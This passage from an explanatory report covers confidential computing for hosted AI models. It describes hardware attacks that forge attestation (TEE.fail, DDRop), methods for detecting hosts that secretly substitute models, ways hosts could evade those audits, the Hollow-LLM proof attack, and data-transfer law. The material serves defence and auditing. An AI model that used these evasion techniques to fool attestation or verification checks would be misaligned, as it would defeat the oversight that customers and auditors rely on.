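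Whoever controls the key service could change the policy and release the key to a different program. Schambach and colleagues run the service in its own trusted execution environment so that customers can check it as well. The hospitals could also run the service themselves.

The design does not cover some threats. The company can switch the machine off at any time, so attestation does not protect availability. The company may also learn something from how the virtual machine uses memory, even if it cannot read the contents. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool of the same name that lets a host trace the memory accesses of virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. Such traces can reveal data if a program's memory accesses depend on that data, as when a language model looks up each word in a table. AMD considers these techniques known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent, and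 advises developers to write programs whose behaviour does not depend on secrets.

### How much speed the protection costs

The protection hardly slows the graphics processor's own calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested NVIDIA's B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. Multiplying large matrices, which is most of a language model's work, ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The graphics processor protects its own memory with access controls instead of encryption, so using that memory adds little delay. But the transfer rate between the main processor and the graphics processor fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, because one side must encrypt the data and the other decrypt it.

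Commands to the graphics processor have to cross the same encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each one took about 12 microseconds longer on a B200, another Blackwell processor:

extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

A step produces the next token for every request that the processor is handling. A model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 commands per step. At 12 microseconds per command, that adds about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. When the processor handles more requests at once, each step takes longer but the number of commands stays about the same, so the added delay makes up a smaller share of the step.

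*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests an older Hopper processor rented from Google Cloud. For the smaller of two models, protection reduced the speed from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second. The paper reports this as a gap of 17.7% because it divides the difference by the protected speed, but the fall is 15% of the normal speed. Schambach and colleagues seem to calculate their percentages in the same way, so the table converts both sets of figures to falls from normal speed.

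| Processor | Model and workload | Fall in tokens per second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 (Hopper) | Qwen3, 30 billion | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| H200 (Hopper) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, one request at a time | 39% | Schambach and colleagues |
| H200 (Hopper) | The same model, 64 requests at a time | 26% | Schambach and colleagues |
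| B200 (Blackwell) | Qwen3, 8 billion, standard software | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, modified software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 (Blackwell) | GPT-OSS, 120 billion, light traffic | 1% | Yin and Wang |
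| B300 (Blackwell) | Qwen3.6, 27 billion, heavy traffic | 13% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 (Blackwell) | Gemma 4, 26 billion, heavy traffic | 28% | Yin and Wang |

Model size explains little of this variation. The model with 229 billion weights lost far less speed than one with 8 billion, mainly because of the software. Standard programs copy finished tokens out of the graphics processor while it works on the next ones. In protected mode, the main program must wait for each copy, which leaves the graphics processor idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate part of the program, which removed most of the loss. In a different test of Qwen3.6, Yin and Wang raised the protected speed from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second by changing one setting. The unprotected speed was 4,522, so the change recovered 57% of the loss.

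The remaining overhead with several graphics processors comes mostly from encrypting the data they exchange. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s instead of eight halved the overhead to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed. Training requires more of these exchanges, and each training step took 11% to 13% longer on eight B200s, or 24% longer with 8-bit arithmetic.

The hospitals' model would read an image and a long note and return a short list of diagnoses, so on several processors its loss of throughput might be closer to the 14% in the table than to the 3%. Many hospitals could tolerate even a 39% loss. A busy service would need about 64% more processors to do the same work (1 / 0.61), but five hospitals would probably leave most of one processor's capacity unused. Delays might matter more to their doctors. On the H100, the first word of an answer took 22% to 28% longer to appear.

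These results are a rough guide. The Blackwell figures come from employees of two companies in this field, Phala and Confidential.ai, and many are from single runs. None of the speed tests checked whether the protection worked, and Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, a feature that checks software as a machine starts.

### Graphics processors that share a switch

Attestation covers less when a model needs several graphics processors. The eight processors in a B300 server exchange data through shared switches. The host can divide the processors into groups of one, two, four or eight and rent the groups to different customers. To keep the groups separate, the host sets up the switches with a program called Fabric Manager, which it runs outside the customers' protected virtual machines.

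According to Yin and Wang, a customer can check its own virtual machine, the mode and signed report of each graphics processor, and the state of the connections as seen from inside that machine. The customer cannot check which version of Fabric Manager the host is running, how the host has configured it, or the routing tables that determine where data can go, so it has to trust the host about these.

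Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, so a false routing table would probably disrupt a computation more easily than expose it. Yin and Wang did not test such an attack. In their trials, two customers had two graphics processors each, and each customer saw only their own. A fault in the host's software prevented Yin and Wang from running calculations on a group of eight processors.

Hosts of Hopper servers avoided the problem by renting the whole set of linked processors to one customer, even if that left some idle. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a protected virtual machine and signing the routing tables. The hospitals could instead use one processor. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 120 billion weights on a single B200, and a diagnostic model is unlikely to need more than one.

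### How TEE.fail extracted the signing keys

Encrypted data constantly pass between the main processor and the separate memory chips over a connection called the memory bus. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), disclosed in October 2025, describes an attack that uses a small device on this bus. The researchers built the equipment for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. An earlier estimate for such a set-up was about $170,000.

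The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value. Suppose a program writes either "yes" or "no" to one place in memory, and these are always encrypted as K7 and Q2. An observer who learns that K7 means "yes" can read every later answer without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the method so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

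Chuang and colleagues watched the encrypted values while Intel's software signed something with the provisioning key. The values revealed which table entries the software had looked up, which depended on the key. The researchers matched the values to the entries and recovered the key from a fully updated machine. They could then sign a false report for any computer, with whatever measurements a customer expected.

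They tested this on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary applications in protected virtual machines, which Yin and Wang also used for their speed tests. The researchers ran one of the applications, a website for using a language model, without any protection. They presented a false report for the main processor and passed off a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and the application passed attestation. If the hospitals relied on an application like this, their key service would release the key to a machine whose owner could read every X-ray.

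Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption in existing processors. They expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### When the host is the attacker

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* notes that both companies had responded the same way to two attacks on an older type of memory.

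This limit is reasonable for a customer who trusts the company that owns the data centre. The hardware is still meant to protect that customer against intruders from the internet, other customers on the same machine, and administrators who have passwords but no access to the building. But the hospitals would be using the hardware because they do not want to trust the company. TEE.fail requires control of the operating system and access to the memory slots. A cloud company already has both, and so would a government that had taken possession of the machine or could compel the company to cooperate.

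The limit matters even more in open training runs, where every participant owns its machine. Chuang and colleagues note that some blockchain networks admit any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is. A participant with an extracted key could pass that check while running any software it chose, so attestation alone cannot replace the validators and trusted verifiers that these runs now use.

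Some networks have responded by requiring proof that a machine is in a recognised data centre, or by accepting only processors whose location they know. These measures would keep out a stranger with a false report, but would not protect against the data centre's owner. The five hospitals might do better to keep a protected machine in one of their own buildings and release keys only to its processor. The other four would then have to trust that hospital's staff with physical access, which is easier than trusting an unknown technician abroad.

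### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a device built from $159 worth of parts that interferes with memory instead of just observing it. It exploits a different gap in the encryption. The processor can check that a value in memory decrypts correctly, but not that it is the latest one. The device blocks selected writes, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were current.

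On Intel's TDX, the researchers used the DDRop attack to replace the measurements of a virtual machine they controlled with those of a trusted program. The processor then signed the false measurements itself. The attack doesn't require a stolen key, so revoking stolen keys would not stop it. It works even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that in the default mode, the researchers could also read another customer's virtual machine and then restore its memory to hide the intrusion.

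The attacker has to install the device once, which takes minutes, and can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that a dishonest technician could install it, someone could tamper with the hardware during delivery, or a government could compel access.

Other recent attacks need no physical access to the machine, so chip makers cannot dismiss them as physical attacks. *Mior* (2026) targets AMD's SEV-SNP while the machine is starting. The attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device under their control, so the start-up checks pass although important protections were never set up. The host can then read and change the memory of a customer's virtual machine or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets the host's software recover traces of a protected virtual machine's data from the processor's cache. SEV-SNP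 is meant to defend against the host's software, so these attacks reflect worse on AMD than TEE.fail did.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Even if the hardware works, the hospital may send its data to a different machine from the one it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. An attacker can redirect a connection so that the customer verifies a genuine protected server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

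The flaw affects services already in use, including Private Processing, which Meta built for WhatsApp, and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems. Attestation is supposed to let WhatsApp's users send data to Meta's servers without trusting Meta, but an attacker who diverted the connection would receive the data on a machine that nobody had checked. The flaw has a high severity rating. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is using formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's design, as it develops new standards for attested connections.

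## Checking that a remote provider ran the promised model

A hospital that sends prompts to a cloud company's machines cannot tell from the answers alone which model produced them. The company can save money by running a smaller model, an older release or a compressed copy while charging for the model the hospital named. It may also add hidden instructions to the prompt, or change the model by mistake. In any of these cases, the hospital's test results would no longer apply, because they cover only the model as tested.

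Attested hardware can provide evidence of what ran, but it requires particular chips and has the weaknesses described above. A customer can instead check the answers for signs that the host substituted another model, or ask the host to supply extra information with the answers.

### What audits have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) audited 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. For each endpoint, they collected about ten answers to each of 20 or 25 prompts, and the same number of reference answers from the weights Meta had published. Their test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. If the endpoint's answers resemble the reference answers less than the answers within each set resemble one another, the two sources probably differ. The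 test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1.

The output of some endpoints differed from that of Meta's weights as much as a completely different model's would have. But the test cannot show why an endpoint differs. The host might have compressed the weights, watermarked its text, or made a mistake in the software that chooses words. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would affect the answers.

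Audits in 2026 found larger discrepancies among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested eight models on three of the services. A fingerprinting program, which compares answers with those of known models, flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints as running a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. However, four of the 11 resembled a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. In a controlled test, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes.

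The most worrying result for a hospital is that Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprinting program still identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three, so a hospital that checked only the model's identity would have missed one of the worst faults in the audit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the drop.

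Differences are also common among ordinary hosts. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model through the marketplace OpenRouter. In ten pairs, the two hosts' answers differed by more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. These figures do not measure fraud, because a sensitive test will also detect the different number formats and software that honest hosts use.

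### Why the same request gets different answers

Running the same request on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers usually fails as a check, even if the host is honest, because language models choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, but rounding can still make the answers vary. Rounding also makes compressed models hard to reproduce.

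The order in which numbers are added also affects the result. With two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 rounds to 10, and adding another 0.4 gives 10 again, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 10 + 0.8 rounds to 11. The order a processor uses depends on its type, its software and how many other customers' requests it is handling. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same request at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

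A dishonest host can blame rounding when its output doesn't match the promised model's. A substitute model can also be hard to detect, because a slightly altered copy given the same random numbers often picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. Useful tests have to measure how large the differences are and combine evidence from many tokens.

Some software instead removes the rounding differences by adding numbers in the same order however many requests the machine is handling, so the same model, program and type of processor always give identical results. The hospitals could then repeat a request with the same random numbers and reject any answer that differed by even one token. This bit-exact repetition would expose any change that affected the answer, but only on the requests they repeated. They would also need the same software and type of processor as the host, and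 many hosts use several types of processor.

### Tests that need only the answers

Researchers often summarise a test's performance with the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(cheating score > honest score) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

If three honest hosts score 1, 2 and 3, and two cheating hosts score 2.5 and 4, there are six ways to pair a cheating host with an honest one. The cheating host scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

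Bruckner's test uses questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased towards different answers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The test asks ten questions in four languages and compares the frequency of each answer with its frequency at a trusted endpoint. Collecting these frequencies for 165 models cost $34. The AUC was 0.971, but it fell to 0.880 when the reference came from a different host, because the host also affects the answers. The test excludes models that always reason before answering.

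A host may use the cheap model for only some requests, to save money with less risk of discovery. *IRIS*, the test that Zhang, Zhang and Qin developed, is designed for this. It asks for short random strings and counts the answers that would be unusual for the promised model. If the auditor also has samples from the suspected substitute, it can estimate the share of requests that the substitute answered:

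share = (observed rate − honest rate) / (substitute's rate − honest rate)

If 5% of the real model's answers are unusual in this sense, 65% of the substitute's are, and the auditor observes 23%, the estimated share of requests the substitute handles is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05), or 30%. Halving that share doubles the number of requests the auditor needs if the substitute often gives answers that the real model almost never gives, and quadruples it if the two models differ only slightly.

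*API-TAIL* (2026) makes more allowance for honest differences between hosts. It requires the promised model's weights, which it uses to calculate how surprising each answer is:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is high if the model gave it a low probability. Unusual settings shift the scores of all an honest host's answers, so the test first finds the temperature that brings their average closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, which are more likely to come from another model, and compares this count with the counts the real model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

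| Test | Requests | Detection | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Typically 77% for compression or watermarks | A small share of substituted answers |
| Bruckner | About 600 | False alarms and misses both 7.3% | Partial substitution, which the study did not test |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 80 | 85% on average if 30% of answers come from a substitute | Close relatives of the promised model |
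| *API-TAIL* | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases if 10% come from a substitute | Some older releases of the same model |

The 85% in the table excludes about a fifth of the model pairs, which were too similar for the test to tell apart. *API-TAIL* flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time and cost less than $0.16 per audit. When the substitute was the previous release of a Qwen model, run by its developer, the test never detected 10% substitution in ordinary requests and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When another host ran the same older model, the test detected 10% substitution 69% of the time. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated to accept the same honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the setting where both tests ran.

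All these tests are cheap and require no cooperation from the host, but a host that recognises the questions could send them to the promised model. Bruckner argues that auditors can avoid this by rewording the questions, though the study did not test this. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which fine-tuning helped a weaker model pass as a stronger one in fingerprint tests.

### Sharing random seeds and activations

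Much of the uncertainty disappears if the host and the customer use the same random numbers. Many systems choose the token with the highest value of

score + temperature × random number

In the method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR, a shared seed fixes the random numbers used to choose each token. The customer gives the prompt and the host's answer to a trusted copy of the model, which reads the whole answer in one pass, typically three to five times faster than generating it. At each position, the customer adds the random numbers to the copy's token scores and calculates how far the host's token falls below the highest-scoring one. If "effusion" scores 7.2 and the host wrote "pneumonia", which scores 7.1, the gap of 0.1 could be due to rounding, but a gap of 3 would be much harder to explain.

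With an honest host, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, the test reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. This AUC is stricter than the one defined earlier because it covers only false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Detecting subtler changes takes more tokens, about 1,000 to 5,000 if the host compresses only the key-value cache. For one model tested with several types of processor, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

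The hospitals have the weights of their own diagnostic model, so they could use this method if the host accepted their seeds and disclosed how it chooses tokens. If the host refused, the hospitals could send test requests at temperature zero, which need no seed, but the host might run the real model only for those. The method is also untested with speculative decoding, which produces answers faster. The experiments used text models, so the hospitals would have to calibrate the method for X-rays.

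Activations provide evidence more quickly because they can reveal a change even when the chosen token is the same. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. The method encodes them in 258 bytes, and the verifier recomputes them and checks that they are close enough. It made no errors in tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion weights.

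*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a decentralised training run that used TOPLOC to check text generated on untrusted machines. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generation. The verifier checked randomly chosen batches, and the system rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work, so cheating on any batch was risky.

Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold is too loose to detect small changes such as compression. Their version, Activation-DiFR, instead sends random combinations of the activations. It detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods.

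Neither activation method shows that the promised model wrote the text. A host could write an answer with a cheaper model, run the promised model over the finished text once, and send the resulting activations. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) found that a similar trick took only about 3% less time on one system. The saving might be larger elsewhere, since models read text faster than they write it. Checking the shared seed as well would expose the trick, because the cheaper model would often choose the wrong tokens.

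If customers ask for activations only after they receive an answer, the host can run the real model just for the answers they ask about. Liu therefore has the host send every answer with a hash of its activation records for all positions. The customer then picks random positions to check, and the host cannot alter those records without changing the hash. The method caught all 17 substitutes tested, on models with up to 9 billion weights, and added at most 2.1% to the running time when the host processed 32 requests together.

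### How many requests to check

Customers do not have to check every answer. Suppose a host cheats on 1% of requests, and the hospitals check k requests at random with a perfect test. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest answer, so the chance of catching at least one cheat is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

This is about 63% for 100 checks and 95% for 300. The total number of requests hardly affects these figures, so sampling works well for large services.

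Real tests also raise false alarms. If a test wrongly fails 1% of honest answers, 100 checks of an honest host have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. The hospitals would then have to judge the host by whether it failed more often than an honest host would.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling scheme for auditing providers that keep their weights secret. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and later asks the provider to prove how it answered some of them. The proof shows how far the scores behind the chosen tokens were from those of a full-precision version of the promised model, without disclosing the weights. It can also expose overbilling, which customers cannot otherwise detect when a provider charges for reasoning tokens it hides.

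The proofs can come from trusted hardware or from cryptography. Guo and colleagues report a loss of about 1% in the host's speed. To show that even a weak test can be enough, they consider one that catches only 1% of cheated answers and never flags an honest one. If the host cheats on 10% of requests, a 95% chance of catching it requires

log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 audits

If the host cheats on 1% of requests instead, the same formula gives about 30,000.

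The scheme assumes that the host cheats to make money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and cannot recognise the auditor. These assumptions are reasonable for a host that is cutting costs, but not for one that alters a single patient's diagnosis. Even a perfect test, applied to 3,000 randomly chosen answers out of a million, would have only a 0.3% chance of catching the altered one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and hollow models

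A zero-knowledge proof can, in principle, verify which model produced each answer without revealing the weights or relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the declared model, run with those weights, produced that answer from the user's prompt.

As with proofs of training, the main obstacle is computation. Ong and colleagues estimate that an earlier system would need about 23 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes the work easier to divide by proving each layer separately and using hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. For GPT-2-Small, which has 12 layers and about 124 million weights, the proofs would total about 83 kilobytes. Wang projects that they would take about 14 minutes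 on one graphics processor, or two minutes on 12. The largest complete layer Wang measured was a sixth as wide as GPT-2-Small's and took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. Another system, zkGPT, reportedly proves an inference by GPT-2 in about 25 seconds.

Wang's method is meant for medical or legal decisions that can wait for a proof, and for later audits, but not for live chat. The customer has to check every layer to get the full guarantee. Checking only the most sensitive layers takes less work, but a host that knew which layers were checked could cheat in the rest. The host can still read the prompt.

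In July 2026, Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, showed that a valid proof can certify a computation other than the one the customer cares about. Their attack uses the fact that each part of a layer adds its result to its input:

output = input + f(input)

If the provider sets the last weights in f to zero, f(input) is always zero and the layer's output equals its input. A provider could therefore take a 12-layer model, insert 12 layers that do nothing, and sell it as a 24-layer model. The proof for all 24 layers would be valid because every equation holds, but the provider could skip the 12 inserted layers when answering customers. Gong and colleagues also describe a way to make a model look wider than it is.

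The proof correctly shows that the answer matches the committed weights, but it does not show that a large model did the computation. The provider still cannot change the weights after committing to them, so a customer who tested the committed model would keep getting the quality it measured. However, the customer might be paying a large model's price for a small one.

The attack works only if the weights are secret. The hospitals know the weights of their own diagnostic model, so they could calculate the commitment themselves and reject any proof based on different weights. If they rented a model with secret weights, they could judge it only by the quality of its answers.

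## Laws that decide where data may go and who can demand it

Some laws let a government order a host to hand over a hospital's prompts or stop serving the hospital, even if the host runs exactly the model it promised. Others determine whether the hospital may send the prompts abroad at all. These laws differ between countries, so suppose hospital A is in Spain, B in France, C in the United Kingdom, D in the United States and E in China.

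### Three questions behind "data sovereignty"

Sellers of "sovereign" cloud services use the word for at least three things: where the data are stored, who controls the machine and the encryption keys, and which governments can compel someone to disclose the data or cut off the service.

*DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026) separates the first two questions. Data residency means that the data and relevant logs stay within a chosen legal territory. Administrative sovereignty means that an institution controls the operator, the keys, the access rules and the audit trail. The answer to the third depends on which governments have authority over the companies involved, wherever the machines are. The table shows how the answers can differ for B.

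| Arrangement | Where are the data? | Who controls the machine and keys? | Who could compel disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's own server | France | B | France |
| A US company's data centre in France | France | The US company | France and the US |
| A French company's data centre in the US | US | The French company | France and the US |
| A US company stores files that B has encrypted | France | The company has the machine, B has the keys | France and the US, but the company can hand over only encrypted files |

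Many countries have localisation laws, which require certain data to stay within their borders. Australia has such a law for health records, and Russia has one for its citizens' personal data. These laws do not stop foreign governments from accessing the data if a foreign company runs the data centre. They also make the data easier for the local government to access, and some governments have openly said that this is the purpose.

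Even residency is hard to guarantee. Kakkad and colleagues point out that the rule has to hold during retries, machine failures and log collection. A host could normally keep B's X-rays in France but send them to Virginia when its French machines are overloaded.

European regulators also generally treat access to data by a separate organisation in another country as a transfer, even when the data itself does not move. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed.

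### How personal data may leave the European Union

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), A and B may send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the data keep a level of protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. They have three main options:

1. The European Commission may have issued an adequacy decision, which declares that a country protects personal data well enough. Data can then go there without further authorisation. The United Kingdom has such a decision, so A and B can send data to C.
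2. Without one, the hospital can sign a contract with the recipient, usually on standard terms that the Commission has approved. It must also check whether the other country's laws would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises.
3. The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as a patient's explicit consent. Regulators interpret these narrowly, so they are a poor basis for routine use.

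The United States has had three adequacy decisions. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, both because of American intelligence agencies' access to European data. The third, adopted in July 2023, underpins the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. It covers only organisations that join and publicly commit to its rules. In November 2026, there were more than 3,700 of them.

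The cloud company could be one of them, but D probably could not. Only organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Transportation can join the framework, and the FTC has no general authority over non-profits, which include most American hospitals. A and B would therefore need a contract with D even while the framework is in force.

The framework may matter most to A, because Spanish law requires public bodies to keep within the EU any systems that handle data about users of the national health service. The law allows transfers elsewhere mainly to countries with an adequacy decision, so if the framework no longer applied, a contract with an American host might not be enough.

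### The challenges to the EU-US framework

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. The court refused on 3 September 2025. According to its announcement, reproduced in IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), the court found that American data protection was adequate on the date of the 2023 decision, and it did not consider later developments.

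Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by 19 November 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the Data Protection Review Court, an American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Latombe argues that it is not independent and that no law established it, because it rests on an order by former President Biden and a regulation by the Attorney General. The other two concern the bulk collection of data without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and the President's power to update the permitted purposes in secret.

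On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court struck down as unconstitutional a rule that the President could dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, overruling a precedent from 1935. This created a problem for the European Commission's adequacy decision, which had cited the rule as evidence that the FTC was independent.

The privacy organisation noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the cases that ended the first two frameworks, wrote to the Commission the next day. *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026) argues that the EU's treaties require an independent authority to supervise data protection, and that a country with an adequacy decision needs one too because it must offer equivalent protection. It argues that the Commission relied on the FTC for this role, but that the American constitution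 now rules out the FTC's independence. The letter asks the Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision in an orderly way, with transition periods.

Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that the officials who run the framework take the opposite view. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce said that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments and that few complaints would reach it, because companies and arbitrators deal with them first. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the assessment was continuing, but expected no consequences for the framework. Klingvall added that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side and did not affect other ways of transferring data, such as contracts.

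Greenstein's argument does not fully answer noyb's, because an authority can keep enforcing the rules without being independent. The legal dispute is about how much independence matters. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether a country has an independent authority when assessing its data protection. Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, writes for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, that this is "one of the key elements" of the assessment. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) goes further and treats it as a precondition. It cites a 2010 ruling in which the Court of Justice required European regulators to be free of political influence even when they supervise only private companies. If the court applied the same standard to the FTC, the framework would be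 at serious risk.

noyb also argues that the ruling undermines the Data Protection Review Court, since a president cannot create by order an independence that Congress cannot create by law. This part of the case looks weaker. Verfassungsblog observes that limits the executive places on itself do not raise the same constitutional problem, and suggests that a president could restore the FTC's independence by a similar order. An opinion piece, IAPP's *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* (2026), also rejects noyb's extension of the ruling. However, noyb is right that a president can revoke an order, so protection of this kind is less secure than a law.

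Companies can use the framework until the Commission repeals it or a court annuls it. Duball reports that Schrems had not yet filed a new case. If a court did annul the framework, the hospitals' options would depend on the reason. If the only reason were the FTC's lack of independence, B could switch to a contract with its American host. If the reason were surveillance, as Latombe wants, the contract would have the same weakness, because it would not bind an intelligence agency.

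### When a government demands data held abroad

Suppose B's host is an American company that keeps all of B's data in France. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or other legal order can require a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The law covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public, which probably includes a company that hosts AI models.

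Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign order does not by itself justify handing over personal data unless an international agreement supports it. The host could then have to break either American or European law. The CLOUD Act includes a special procedure for challenging some orders that conflict with foreign law, but a provider can use it only if the other country has an agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom does.

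Like the United States, the EU lets its authorities demand data from some providers wherever the data are stored. Its e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers providers that serve customers in the EU. China's Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state-security bodies lawfully request data. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without government approval, so E could face the same conflict as B's host.

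Encryption helps if only the hospital has the keys, since the CLOUD Act does not require a provider to decrypt files it cannot read. It helps much less when the host runs a model, because an ordinary host has to decrypt the X-ray first. In its *Recommendations 01/2020*, finalised in 2021, the EDPB could not think of an effective technical safeguard for a cloud company that needs readable data in a country where the authorities' powers go too far. Trusted hardware might now provide one, though it is open to attack because the host physically controls the machine.

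The EDPB did accept one method that resembles the two-server schemes for secure aggregation. A hospital can split its data between processors in different countries so that neither part reveals anything on its own. The authorities in those countries must not be able to combine the parts, so two processors in the same country, or in countries that cooperate closely, would be a poor choice.

### American and Chinese limits on health data

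American law also restricts what D can send abroad. The HIPAA privacy law protects patient records from unauthorised disclosure, and a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, adds limits based on national security. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the rule's "countries of concern" as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. eCFR's *Title 28*, part of the continuously updated online federal regulations, still contained the rule in July 2026.

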